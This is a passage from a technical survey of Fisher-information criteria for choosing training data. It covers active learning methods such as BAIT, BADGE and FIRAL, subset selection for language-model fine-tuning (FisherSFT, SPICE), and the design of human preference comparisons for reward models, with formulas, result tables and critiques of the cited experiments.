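Ash and colleagues tested a network with one hidden layer of 128 units on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a dataset from the OpenML collection. They also tested ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on SVHN and CIFAR-10. They tried batches of 10, 100 and 1,000 on each of these five pairings of network and dataset, for a total of 15 settings, and ran each setting five times, starting from 100 randomly chosen labeled examples.

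The BAIT results appear as learning curves and counts of statistically significant wins, without a table of accuracies. BAIT won more often than random selection and three other methods at each batch size and with each type of network. In the three settings shown in detail, it was at least as good as the best alternative, which differed from one setting to the next. The experiments set the ridge to 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 1 elsewhere. Anyone using BAIT would have to choose that number before having many labels to tune it on.

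In a simpler experiment, Ash and colleagues trained linear classifiers on two fixed representations of MNIST, one learned by a network and one produced by a random projection. BAIT beat greedy selection by the determinant on both, and by a larger margin on the random projection. When they removed L, which leaves the A-criterion, BAIT did no better than the other methods. Its advantage in this experiment came from L, which weights directions by how much they matter for predictions on the pool.

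The D-criterion ranks batches without using L, because the determinant of M⁻¹L is det L divided by det M, and det L is the same for every batch. This makes it vulnerable to outliers. Suppose one garbled message among 100,000 has a feature vector of length 10 in a direction no other message shares, while 1 per cent of messages share another direction and have length 1. In a linear regression with noise variance 1 and r = 1, the garbled message has a D-gain of 4.6 and a common one has 0.69. The V-criterion ranks the common message higher because it lowers the average prediction variance by 0.005, compared with 0.001 for the garbled one.

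### BADGE

BADGE, which came shortly before BAIT, represents each example by the last-layer gradient it would produce if the network's most likely label were correct. It then draws a batch at random, favouring examples whose gradients are far from those already drawn. This tends to select uncertain examples, which usually have long gradients, and discourages near-copies.

Ash and colleagues show that this gradient is one of the k columns of V, without the scaling by the label's probability. BADGE is therefore a rough form of D-optimal selection that uses a rank-one approximation to each information matrix. This approximation gives uncertain examples more weight than the true information does. For example, take two logistic regression examples with feature vectors of the same length, where the model gives the most likely class a probability of 50 per cent for the first and 90 per cent for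 the second. The first has 2.8 times the information of the second, but 25 times the squared gradient under BADGE's assumed label. BADGE also needs a most likely class, so it does not work for regression.

### FIRAL and its guarantee

*FIRAL* (Chen and Biros, 2024) minimises the same Fisher ratio as BAIT but replaces the greedy search with one that has a guarantee. It solves the convex relaxation, then picks examples one at a time using a rounding method adapted from Allen-Zhu and colleagues. The model is a multi-class logistic regression on fixed features.

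They proved upper and lower bounds on the excess loss like those described earlier for the V-criterion. They also tested the link between the ratio and the excess loss on artificial data with eight features and up to eight classes. When they stretched or shrank the distribution of training inputs, the excess loss rose almost in proportion to the ratio. This is a favourable case because the labels came from the model itself.

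The guarantee on selection needs far more labels than the experiments used. With d features and c classes, let q = d(c − 1). To come within a factor of 1 + ε of the best ratio, where ε is below 1, the batch must contain at least

(32q + 16√q)/ε²

examples. Chen, Wen and Biros (2024), in *A Scalable Algorithm for Active Learning*, tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20 features and ten classes, so q is 180 and the theorem needs about 6,000 labels even for a factor of two. They bought ten labels per round from a pool of 3,000.

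FIRAL still had higher accuracy than BAIT, random selection and three other methods in Chen and Biros's tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a 50-class subset of ImageNet. But its lead over random selection on the ImageNet subset became marginal in later rounds. BAIT did poorly on that subset at first, when its first 50 images covered only 21 of the 50 classes. FIRAL's first 50 covered 37, and 50 random draws from equally common classes would cover about 32. Chen and Biros plot a single run each for BAIT and FIRAL, saying that other starting samples made no significant difference.

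FIRAL computes the relaxed optimum as part of its method. Comparing BAIT's greedy batch with that optimum would have shown how close the batch came to the best possible ratio, but the main comparison reports only accuracy. Ash and colleagues' deep-network results also report accuracy without the value of the trace. Beating random selection in either study therefore does not show whether the greedy search was near-optimal.

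Chen, Wen and Biros sped up FIRAL by estimating traces from random vectors and, in the second step, ignoring links between the weights of different classes. Selection became about 29 times faster on the ImageNet subset and 177 times faster on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 categories. Where they could run both versions, accuracy was almost the same. The fast version also beat random selection on ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, choosing 200 images per round from a pool of 50,000. When they made some CIFAR-10 classes up to ten times as common as others, random selection lost accuracy, but FIRAL lost almost none.

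### Re-tests with pretrained features

Huseljic, Hahn and colleagues (2024) give the clearest independent figures for BAIT in *Fast Fishing*. They froze DINOv2, an image network pretrained without labels, and trained only a new last layer. This setup is close to the logistic regression the theory describes. They averaged accuracy over the whole learning curve and repeated each experiment ten times. The figures listed below random selection's accuracy are gains over it, in percentage points.

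| Selection method | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Snacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (accuracy, %) | 82.05 | 85.79 | 71.93 |
| BADGE | +2.55 | +3.91 | +3.08 |
| BAIT, diagonal of the matrix only | +1.25 | +3.43 | +0.77 |
| BAIT, most likely label only | +4.63 | +5.61 | +7.50 |
| BAIT, all labels | +5.37 | +6.54 | +8.07 |
| BAIT, yes-or-no version | +5.74 | +6.45 | +8.60 |

The diagonal approximation lost between about half and nine tenths of BAIT's gain, as expected if links between weights matter. Using only the most likely label lost much less. BAIT then uses the same gradients as BADGE, but it still beat BADGE on all three datasets. Leaving out the other labels accounts for only 11 to 35 per cent of the gap between BADGE and full BAIT, so most of the gap must come from the objective or the search.

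The yes-or-no version of BAIT considers only whether the network's top prediction for each example is right. It needs just one small matrix per example, and on CIFAR-10 it ran about nine times faster than full BAIT on a graphics processor. Huseljic and colleagues proposed this version, so they had a stake in its success, but full BAIT, which another group developed, did about as well. On six further datasets, for which full BAIT needed too much memory, the yes-or-no version gained between 1.5 points (ImageNet) and 18.2 points (Flowers-102). It was the best method on eight of the nine datasets.

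These averages give early rounds as much weight as late ones. BADGE often caught up as labels accumulated, and the yes-or-no version sometimes finished below it. For a company that will buy 1,000 labels regardless, the end of the curve is more relevant than the average.

BAIT's success here is hard to reconcile with its poor early results in Chen and Biros's experiments. The two studies used different features, different numbers of features and different datasets, and neither study varied these one at a time.

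The choice of features also changes how selection methods rank on text tasks. *No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (2025) compared seven methods on ten text tasks, using frozen features from five strong language models and two weaker baselines. No method was best everywhere. BADGE was among the more robust and benefited from better features. With strong features, starting from a varied sample gave a clear early advantage over starting from a random one.

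In *Are Candidate Models Really Needed for Active Learning?*, Mohan, Manjunath and colleagues (2026) use an untrained network to choose even the first batch of images. Of their three selection rules, taking the images on which the network was least confident usually worked best, and the results were comparable to those of methods that start with a trained model. A good first estimate of the parameters may therefore matter less in practice than the two-phase theory suggests.

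### Augmentation

*On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification* (2025) added images to the training data that were slightly altered to fool the network. On MNIST, BADGE scored 0.825 and random selection 0.808 without these images. With images found by formal verification, which searches systematically for inputs that change the prediction, the scores rose to 0.874 and 0.841, so BADGE's lead roughly doubled.

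On CIFAR-10, BADGE started with a negligible lead over random selection, 0.372 to 0.371, but with the extra images random selection led by 0.388 to 0.382. Random selection with verified images performed best of all the methods tested on that dataset. The company should improve its training procedure, and give the random baseline the same improvements, before deciding whether a selection method like BADGE is worth the effort.

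### Regression networks

For regression with normal errors, the last-layer information depends only on the outer product of the features, which reduces the computation BAIT needs. Ash and colleagues used BAIT to choose training examples for a ResNet-18 that predicted the year of American yearbook photographs and a linear model that predicted rainfall in Austin. They also turned MNIST and SVHN into regression tasks by predicting a number for each class. BAIT consistently matched or beat the best alternative, though random selection was often surprisingly strong.

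Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, tested BAIT on a harder kind of regression, where the same input can lead to several distinct outcomes. In one benchmark, five linked particles can each settle in either of two positions. The network predicts a probability distribution and is scored by the negative log-likelihood of the test outcomes, where lower is better. The pool had 50,000 inputs, and the figures are averages over five runs.

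| Benchmark | Labels | Random | BAIT | Best method in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of three normal distributions | 1,100 | 39.7 | 32.3 | 30.6 |
| Linked particles | 1,100 | 518 | 281 | 71 |
| Competing material phases | 550 | 2.21 | 2.19 | 1.99 |

BAIT clearly beat random selection on the first two benchmarks and roughly tied with it on the third. Guilhoto and colleagues' method, which selects inputs where several networks predict different distributions, was best on the second and tied for best on the third. They say Fisher-based selection collapses when the distinct outcomes do not show up in the inputs. That fairly describes the gap between BAIT and their method on the particle benchmark, but BAIT still did far better than random selection there.

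To save computation, they estimated BAIT's information matrices from one of their eight networks, using one randomly drawn outcome per candidate. They attribute BAIT's failure on the third benchmark to the noise in this estimate. A fuller estimate would have increased the study's graphics-processor time from about 25 hours to more than 100.

This explanation is plausible because, with a single normally distributed output, an estimate from one random draw equals the true information times the square of a standard normal variable. Among 50,000 candidates, the most overestimated would typically appear about 18 times as informative as it is. With 20 independent outputs, the errors partly average out, and the most overestimated would appear only about three times as informative. The third benchmark has one output, and the particle benchmark has 20. Ash and colleagues' regression rule avoids this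 noise because it needs no random draws, but it assumes normal errors, an assumption these benchmarks were designed to violate.

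## What retraining experiments found for language models

Most published retraining experiments with language models study subset selection rather than label acquisition. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its last layer has a separate set of weights for every token in the vocabulary. This makes its information matrix harder to handle than an image classifier's.

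### How FisherSFT shrinks the matrix

Deb, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2025), in *FisherSFT*, apply greedy D-selection to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example text. They use the last-layer approximation. At each position in a sentence, the network turns the preceding tokens into a vector x of d numbers, and the last layer turns x into a probability for each of L possible next tokens. This is a multi-class logistic regression with the next token as the label. Summed over every position in the chosen sentences, its information matrix is

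M = Σ (diag(p) − pp′) ⊗ xx′

where p holds the token probabilities and ⊗ multiplies each entry of the matrix on its left by the whole matrix on its right. M has dL rows. With d = 1,000 and L = 100,000, roughly the sizes that Deb and colleagues have in mind, it has 10^16 entries.

To shrink it, they assume that some positive number γ is a lower bound on diag(p) − pp′ in every direction and at every position. Replacing that matrix with γ times the identity leaves L identical blocks, so

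log det M ≥ L log det(γ Σ xx′)

(The paper has d in front instead of L, which does not change the selection.) Since γ is constant, the method maximises log det Σ xx′, where Σ xx′ is a d by d matrix with only a million entries.

No such γ exists without a constraint on the parameters, because diag(p) − pp′ sends the all-ones vector to zero, which makes det M zero for every possible list. Requiring the weights to sum to zero across the vocabulary removes that direction. Deb and colleagues impose this constraint for their error bound, but not in the lemma. Even with the constraint, γ cannot exceed the average of the two smallest token probabilities. With 100,000 tokens, that average is at most 0.00001, and usually far less. The inequality is therefore very loose, and a list that maximises its right side may fall well short of the best value on the left.

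The simplification also removes p from the score. FisherSFT is then in effect D-optimal design for a linear regression on the vectors x, so it favors varied contexts without accounting for the model's uncertainty.

One advantage of this is that retraining the last layer alone would not change the scores, because they do not depend on its weights. Another is that the small matrix reaches full rank quickly. Fifty sentences of 20 tokens each supply 1,000 vectors, which span 1,000 directions if they are linearly independent.

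### The search and the error bound

The greedy search starts from the identity matrix, which is a ridge term of 1, and each sentence adds one outer product per token. Suppose a sentence has the token vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their outer products add two units of information about the first direction, for a gain of log 3 = 1.10. A simpler method that sums the token vectors first would get zero and give the sentence a gain of zero.

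Deb and colleagues speed up the search with a form of lazy evaluation that processes the pool in batches, which lets a computer update many gains in parallel.

They also prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the largest prediction error for any sentence falls in proportion to dL/√n as the number of selected sentences, n, grows. The proof assumes that the softmax model is correct, that the vectors x and each token's weights have length at most one, and that adding an already selected sentence again would never gain much more than adding the best remaining one.

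The bound is too weak to be useful at realistic sizes. Under those assumptions every token's score lies between −1 and 1, so the error at one position cannot exceed 2√L, or about 632 for 100,000 tokens. Ignoring constants, the bound falls below that limit only after about 25 billion sentences. It also doesn't show an advantage over random selection, whose error also falls as 1/√n once the sample covers every direction.

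### Testing FisherSFT

Deb and colleagues generated sentences from the same softmax model that FisherSFT assumes, so the model was correct by construction. The simulations used 20 tokens and vectors of ten numbers. FisherSFT needed 1,000 sentences to match the lowest maximum error that the best rival method reached with 2,000. When the vectors came from real word embeddings, FisherSFT needed 1,500 sentences to match the lowest average error that the best rival reached with 2,000.

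The next experiment fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on sentences chosen from 10,000 lines of Shakespeare. For each of 100 opening phrases, GPT-4o compared the text from two fine-tuned models and picked the one that read as more fluent Shakespeare. The table gives the share of comparisons that FisherSFT won. Of the other methods in the table, density sampling favours text unlike the rest of the corpus, and Ask-LLM uses a language model to judge whether each example is worth training on.

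| Sentences selected | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against random selection | 80% | 56% | 60% | 59% | 64% | 74% |
| Against density sampling | 61% | 66% | 68% | 62% | 54% | 84% |
| Against Ask-LLM | 59% | 52% | 68% | 59% | 68% | 74% |

With 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so several of these win rates are individually too close to 50% to be conclusive. But FisherSFT won all 18, which is hard to explain by noise in the judge alone.

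FisherSFT's advantage over random selection is larger in the 5,000-sentence column than at any size from 200 to 2,000. This is odd because the advantage should shrink as the two selections overlap more. At 5,000, each method takes half the corpus, so they share about 2,500 sentences. At 10,000, the selections would be identical and the win rate would be 50 per cent. Random variation between training runs could explain the result. So could sentence length, because the comparison fixes the number of sentences and longer ones tend to score higher, which may have given FisherSFT more text to train on. The log-likelihood of held-out Shakespeare would have tested the theory more directly than a judge's view of fluency.

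FisherSFT saves computation here, but it could save labels only in some tasks. The vectors it uses for scoring depend on the preceding text, so someone has to write a long answer before FisherSFT can score it. But if the answer is a single category at the end of a customer message, a company can compute the last vector from the message alone and choose which messages to label before paying for the labels. Deb and colleagues did not test this.

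### SPICE and the decay of gains

In SPICE, Chang and colleagues start from the same log determinant but use one gradient g per instruction-response pair, computed from the response in the dataset. This makes their matrix an empirical Fisher, and it means the method can save only computation. They split each marginal gain into a baseline, log(1 + g′g/r), and an interaction with the examples already chosen. The interaction is never positive. In the earlier pool with two copies of (3, 0), each copy has a baseline of 2.30. Once one copy is chosen, the other's gain is 0.64, so its interaction is −1.66.

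Their upper bound on the size of the interaction, mentioned earlier, is

C Σ (g′h)²/(r(r + g′g))

where the sum runs over the gradients h already chosen. Small inner products therefore mean low curvature. The constant C is finite only if the chosen examples supply less information than the ridge term in every direction.

This condition is restrictive and excludes the pool with the two copies. It also describes a setting where overlap matters little. If the list of the longest gradients satisfies the condition, that list achieves at least 69 per cent of the best log determinant, even though it ignores overlap. In a check on 512 gradients from the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen2-7B, the bound failed in about 10 per cent of cases.

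Chang and colleagues tried to explain why greedy selection seems to deteriorate faster than the theory predicts. They report that marginal gains halve within 10 to 30 steps, and they attribute this to conflict between gradients. Their curvature measurements suggest a different cause, because curvature was only 0.03 to 0.09 across groups of examples with low, medium and high conflict. At 0.09, interaction can reduce an example's gain by at most 9 per cent, however many examples are chosen before it. If the two measurements used the same ridge term and similar pools, most of the halving must occur because greedy selection takes the longest gradients first, leaving examples that would add less even on their own. At that curvature, greedy selection is also guaranteed to reach at least 95 per cent of the best possible log determinant, so there was little room to improve on it.

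The paper's other evidence is a correlation of −0.79 between an example's conflict and its marginal gain, and one of 0.90 between conflict and the size of the interaction. The main text defines conflict as how far a gradient points against the mean gradient, and sets it to zero if the two point the same way. But the appendix on these measurements defines it as the plain cosine with the mean gradient. Under that definition, −0.79 means that examples agreeing with the average tend to have smaller gains. This is what redundancy would produce, and it contradicts the paper's conclusion. The appendix computes the 0.90 from one minus the conflict score, so it supports the conclusion if conflict is the plain cosine but contradicts it under the main text's definition.

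### The conflict penalty

SPICE subtracts a penalty from each marginal gain. The penalty is the conflict, as the main text defines it, times a weight λ, which is 0.1 in the main experiments. This penalty does not follow from the bound, because the bound depends on squared inner products, which are the same for agreement and opposition. Suppose the list contains (1, 0) and r = 1. The candidates (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have the same outer product, so each would add log 1.5 = 0.41 nats. SPICE lowers only the second score, to 0.31, even though the first candidate is an exact copy of the vector already in the list.

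The penalised score also loses the 63 per cent guarantee, because a candidate's score can rise as the list grows. With (1, 0) on the list, the candidate (−0.1, 0) has a gain of 0.005 and a penalty of 0.1, so its score is about −0.095. Adding (−3, 0) to the list reverses the mean gradient, which removes the penalty and raises the candidate's score to 0.001.

The penalty may still help training for a reason unrelated to information. In logistic regression, if the same message is labelled yes in one example and no in another, the two gradients point in opposite directions and partly cancel when the model trains on both. A rule against opposed gradients can keep such contradictory answers out of the training set.

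But the examples that Chang and colleagues print suggest that this explanation may be incomplete. Three that the penalty excluded seem good, including a sound definition of a linked list. One that SPICE kept gives "Resilient" as the word for a person who stays loyal despite difficulties, which is a doubtful answer.

### The 10 per cent test

Chang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 10 per cent of a collection of 97,500 examples covering mathematics, code and general instructions. They trained adapters instead of the full networks. The scores below are averages over three runs and eight benchmarks. The determinantal method also uses a determinant to favour varied sets, but it uses similarities between examples instead of Fisher information.

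| Training data | Qwen2-7B | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 28.8 |
| Random 10% | 55.5 | 30.1 |
| Greedy Fisher selection, 10% | 55.9 | 30.3 |
| Determinantal method, 10% | 57.0 | 30.4 |
| SPICE, 10% | 58.0 | 31.1 |
| Everything | 56.4 | 30.8 |

In the results most directly relevant to the D-criterion, greedy Fisher selection beat random selection by only 0.4 and 0.2 points. Even those gains are uncertain, because the paper's table of running times lists a score of 55.2 for the Fisher method on Qwen2-7B, which is below random selection.

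SPICE beat random selection by an average of 2.5 points on Qwen2-7B and 1.0 on LLaMA2-7B. On LLaMA2-7B, it also beat training on the full dataset by 0.3 points (the paper reports 1.8, which does not match its own averages). About half of the lead over random selection on Qwen2-7B comes from IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum length. SPICE scored 38.6 on it, and random selection scored 28.3. Without IFEval, the average lead falls to about 1.4 points.

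Qwen2-7B scored higher when trained on a well-chosen quarter of the data than on the whole collection, which gave 56.4. A version of SPICE that stops when the marginal gain has halved selected 26 per cent of the data and scored 58.1. Greedy Fisher selection scored 57.0 with about 30 per cent. Part of the benefit of selection probably comes from leaving out harmful data. Someone buying labels cannot count on the same benefit. It is also hard to express SPICE's lead as a reduction in the data needed, because training on ten times as many examples did not reach its score.

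SPICE's implementation departs from the theory in several ways. It chooses 12 examples at a time from pools of 120, so it can select near-copies from different pools. It stores only the diagonal of the information matrix, an approximation that removed at least half of BAIT's advantage on images. It also computes the gradients with a smaller model than the one being trained, which seems to do little harm if both models are from the same family. Qwen2-7B averaged 66.9 on three benchmarks when Chang and colleagues selected its training data with a half-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, compared with 67.1 when they used Qwen2-7B itself. Selecting the data with LLaMA2-7B, which is much larger than the small Qwen2 model, gave 66.1.

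These shortcuts cut the selection time to about three hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 17 hours for the Fisher method. Random selection takes no time. The hours spent on selection reduce any computation the method saves.

### Random selection as a baseline

According to Chang and colleagues, *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and others, 2024) found that randomly selecting 1 or 2 per cent of a large collection of instruction data can match or beat complex selection methods.

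Chang and colleagues' own results mostly agree. Besides SPICE, they tested seven selection methods, including some that estimate each example's difficulty or its influence on a target task. On LLaMA2-7B, all seven finished within 0.4 points of random selection. On Qwen2-7B, five finished within half a point of random, and the other two, the determinantal method and LEAD, did clearly better. They do not report the spread across their three runs, so differences of this size could easily be noise.

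Fine-tuning also leaves little room for selection to help. Training Qwen2-7B on all the data raised its average score by 2.8 points, while training on a random tenth raised it by 1.9.

Random selection did much worse on a problem with far fewer parameters. In *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) study groups of language-model agents that work on a task together. They leave the models unchanged and learn only which agents should message which others, which took 36 to 400 parameters in their tests. With randomly chosen training tasks, accuracy varied widely from run to run, and adding tasks eventually lowered it.

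The method keeps a collection of possible communication graphs and runs the agents on a candidate task under each one. It then updates the distribution of graphs according to which ones succeeded, and scores the task by how much the distribution changed. If every graph succeeds or every graph fails, the distribution stays the same and the task scores zero. On a version of the MMLU knowledge test with adversarial conditions, choosing the tasks used 800,000 tokens and training on them used 120,000. Training on randomly chosen tasks did worse, even with considerably more tokens in total.

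The answers to all the tasks are already known, so this too saves only computation. Yang and colleagues note that averaging over the possible answers would give the usual expected information gain, which someone buying labels could use. The small number of parameters may be one reason selection helped more here than in instruction tuning.

### Determinants in other kinds of training

Several 2026 methods apply the same greedy determinant to training without fixed example answers. *Beyond Prompt Count* (2026) chooses prompts for on-policy distillation, where a student model writes its own responses and learns from a teacher model's assessment of them. For each candidate prompt, the method collects 16 responses and averages their gradients, giving longer responses more weight. It then splits the responses into two groups of eight and keeps only directions that appear in both groups, up to a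 maximum of eight.

This avoids two problems from earlier sections. With only eight directions, a few dozen prompts can measure all of them, so the information matrix is unlikely to be singular. The ridge term is also set from the data, at a thousandth of the pool's average information per direction, which in a pool of 10,000 prompts equals the information from about ten typical ones. The method still has to generate 16 responses to every candidate prompt before it can choose, so it saves no computation on that step.

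The score gives more weight to prompts with many tokens, so it can favour long responses, which take longer to train on. A second version divides each prompt's gain by the relative length of its responses. This is the ranking by gain per unit of budget described earlier, and its worst case is unlikely with thousands of prompts.

*IRDS* (2026) uses the greedy determinant method to choose problems for reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer. The method uses the results of earlier checks on every candidate problem, so it reduces the amount of training but not the work of writing checkable problems.

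The retraining experiments rarely compare a greedy list with the best possible one. *Aligning the Query Space* (2026) makes this comparison on artificial data. Its method, Greedy Information Projection, chooses examples whose features best account for a set of target vectors, and it replaces the exact determinant objective with a linear approximation. In 100 trials with ten random candidates each, its selections stayed close to the best possible value for every list size, while random selection did much worse. Ten candidates have at most 252 subsets of any one size, so checking them all is easy. The test does not show whether the approximation works as well in a pool of 100,000.

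### Determinant against trace

Neither Deb and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues tried the A-criterion. The closest study to a direct comparison comes from scientific modelling. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) describes an agent that chooses experiments to fit mechanistic models, whose parameters represent features of a physical process. The paper compared the D-criterion, the A-criterion, random choice and several other rules on the same candidate experiments. For every candidate, it simulated the new data with 1 per cent noise, refitted the model five times with different noise and measured the error in the logarithms of the parameters.

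The A-criterion did better in a test that measured root-mean-square parameter error, which is what it tries to minimise. *LLM-IDEA* acknowledges that a measure based on volume would have favoured the D-criterion. Working with the logarithms of the parameters also removes the A-criterion's usual dependence on units, because changing a parameter's unit only adds a constant to its logarithm. Network weights can't be treated this way because they can be zero or negative.

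This method is the closest in this section to label acquisition, since a good choice avoids the need for a new experiment. It offers little guidance on which criterion to use for fine-tuning a language model, where the parameters have no meaning of their own and the company cares about predictions. A fair test there would compare both criteria with the V-criterion and random selection on held-out predictions.

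## What experiments found for human preference queries

Companies that train chatbots often ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt. Each comparison is an oversight query. The companies use these choices to fit a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer, and then train the chatbot to write answers with high predicted rewards. To select comparisons by Fisher information, a company needs a model of how people choose between answers.

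### What one comparison can teach

The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives an answer with features a the reward θ′a, and a judge prefers a to b with probability

exp(θ′a)/(exp(θ′a) + exp(θ′b))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(θ′a) turns this into p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ′z)), where z = a − b. This is a logistic regression on the difference between the two answers, so, as shown earlier, one comparison carries the information

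p(1 − p)zz′

Two independent judges who share the same θ disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the first factor is half that probability. The second factor contains only what differs between the answers, so features that depend on the prompt alone cancel, and no number of comparisons can determine their weights. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a common fix, requiring the weights to sum to zero, does not always solve this problem.

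The two factors often conflict. If the current estimate is θ = (1, 0), only the first feature seems to matter.

| Feature difference z | Chance that the first answer wins | p(1 − p) | Squared length of z | Information along z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) | 55% | 0.248 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| (2, 0) | 88% | 0.105 | 4 | 0.42 |
| (6, 0) | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 36 | 0.09 |
| (0, 2) | 50% | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |

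The first pair is nearly a tie, but the answers are so similar that the choice reveals little. In the third pair, the answers differ greatly and the judge's choice is predictable. The last pair is the best because its answers differ in a feature to which the model gives no weight yet. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) derive the same trade-off for general reward models, with the difference between the two reward gradients in place of z.

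### Choosing the comparisons in advance

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, apply the D-criterion to rankings. A judge sees a question with K answers and ranks them all, which the model treats as picking the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. Their method, Dope, represents each list by a matrix Aᵢ, whose columns are the feature differences between every two answers on it. It then finds the shares πᵢ of the budget that maximise

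log det Σ πᵢAᵢAᵢ′

Mukherjee and colleagues extend the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem to lists of K answers and show that some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 lists, where d is the number of features. They also prove that, after n rankings, the largest squared prediction error for any list is at most proportional to K⁶d²/n, ignoring logarithms. Going from two answers to five makes this bound about 244 times larger, even though a ranking of five answers provides more information than a choice between two. The bound grows partly because the error covers more pairs of answers when K is larger, but Mukherjee and colleagues also say that it may be loose in K.

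On randomly generated questions with four answers each, Dope needed 60 rankings to match its closest rivals' results with 100. The reduction was larger on questions from real datasets. On 2,000 questions from Anthropic's preference data, with two answers each, Dope ordered the answers as well with 300 comparisons as random selection did with 1,000. On 2,000 questions from the Nectar dataset, with five answers each, Dope needed 150 rankings to match the results of the best rival, APO, with 500. APO selects the comparison whose outcome the current model predicts least precisely.

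Mukherjee and colleagues ran their experiments under favourable conditions. They fitted a choice model to the stored preferences and simulated new rankings from it, so the model was correct by construction. They also compressed each question and answer until the reward had only 36 or 100 parameters, which a few hundred queries can cover.

In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) present ODPO, a method for choosing which pairs of a language model's answers to show to judges when the model has written several answers to each prompt. ODPO uses a design that keeps the largest prediction variance low. It fixes the whole list of pairs before any judgement arrives, and the features stay fixed too. After T comparisons, picking the answer that the fitted model ranks first is guaranteed to lose at most order d/√T in reward on the worst prompt, ignoring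 logarithms. No method can achieve a better rate in the worst case.

The upper and lower bounds match only in their rate. With 100 features and 10,000 comparisons, the lower bound on the expected loss is 0.0017 and the upper bound is about 75, although the assumptions already limit the loss to 2. The upper bound would drop below 2 only after about 33 million comparisons. The paper's case for ODPO is theoretical, so evidence on whether such a design beats random selection has to come from other studies.

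Dope and ODPO both leave p(1 − p) out of the design because it depends on the unknown θ. This is fairly harmless under their assumption that θ and every answer's features have length at most one, because rewards then differ by at most 2 and p(1 − p) stays between 0.105 and 0.25. If rewards can differ by 6, the factor can vary a hundredfold. Mukherjee and colleagues tried a more adaptive design and saw no benefit with two answers per list, but in simulations Liu and colleagues report a clear benefit from including the factor.

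### Choosing the judge as well

Liu and colleagues select the conversation and the annotator together. They give each annotator a skill β for each topic, and the probability of preferring the first answer becomes 1/(1 + exp(−βθ′z)). The information is then

β²p(1 − p)zz′

Liu and colleagues prove that the most skilled annotator is not always the most informative. When the rewards of two answers differ by 0.2, the choice of an expert with β = 3 carries about eight times as much information as that of a novice with β = 1. When the rewards differ by 2, it carries only about a fifth as much. The novice's occasional mistakes show how large the difference is, while an expert who almost always picks the better answer reveals little beyond which one is better. If the company only wants to know which answer is better, the expert is the better choice for both pairs.

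The method re-estimates θ as judgements arrive and greedily adds the conversation and annotator that most increase the determinant of the information matrix. The covariance of the estimate provably approaches that of the D-optimal design as the number of judgements grows, provided that the model is correct, the annotators' skills are known and the features are fixed.

In a simulation with five parameters and 1,000 judgements, the determinant of the estimate's covariance was about 34,000 times smaller than with random selection, which corresponds to an eightfold reduction in variance in a typical direction. But the reported error in the parameters fell only from 3.30 to 1.25, and an error of 1.25 is no better than guessing zero for every parameter. The D-criterion can improve greatly while one or two directions remain poorly measured.

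Liu and colleagues also tested the method on PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot answers that identifies who gave each rating. They kept the language model Gemma-7b-it fixed and learned a reward from its 3,072 final-layer features, with a budget of 5,000 judgements. They measured how often the reward model preferred the better answer in two outside benchmarks, and how highly people had rated the PRISM answers it picked. The table shows results for batches of 50. The benchmark figures are averages over three AlpacaEval sets and six programming languages.

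| What the method selects | AlpacaEval accuracy | Code accuracy | Human rating of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations and annotators | 87% | 59% | 69.7 |
| Annotators only | 83% | 55% | 69.3 |
| Conversations only | 80% | 55% | 68.4 |
| Conversations only, without p(1 − p) | 81% | 54% | 68.8 |
| Conversations only, by APO | 73% | 51% | 66.2 |
| Nothing (random) | 77% | 55% | 68.7 |

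Choosing both the conversations and the annotators worked best. Choosing only the conversations, which is all a company can do if it cannot tell its annotators apart, beat random selection on AlpacaEval and tied with it on code, but picked slightly lower-rated answers. With batches of 100, those answers averaged 68.4, compared with 69.3 for random selection. Including p(1 − p) brought no consistent benefit on these data, unlike in the simulation.

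The gain from choosing annotators depends on having earlier preference data. Liu and colleagues sorted annotators into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics, which gives 308 skills to estimate from that data. A company without such data would have to buy those judgements first. Each stored comparison contains one person's preference, so there is no record of what a different annotator would have said about the same pair.

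### Writing the answers to compare

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. An answer's reward is a constant c times the log of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under a fixed reference model.

Kveton and colleagues adapted the D-criterion to DPO in 2025, as described in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026). The method greedily adds the pair that raises the determinant most, using an equivalent formula that avoids computing the determinant, and it has a worst-case guarantee on the error in the predicted log-odds. Zhao and Jun test the same selection rule, but on a separate reward model, so their results are only indirect evidence about DPO.

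PILAF generates new pairs instead of choosing them from a pool. Half the time, it draws both answers from the current model, as usual. Otherwise, it draws one answer from a version of the model moved slightly further from the reference model, and the other from a version moved slightly closer to it.

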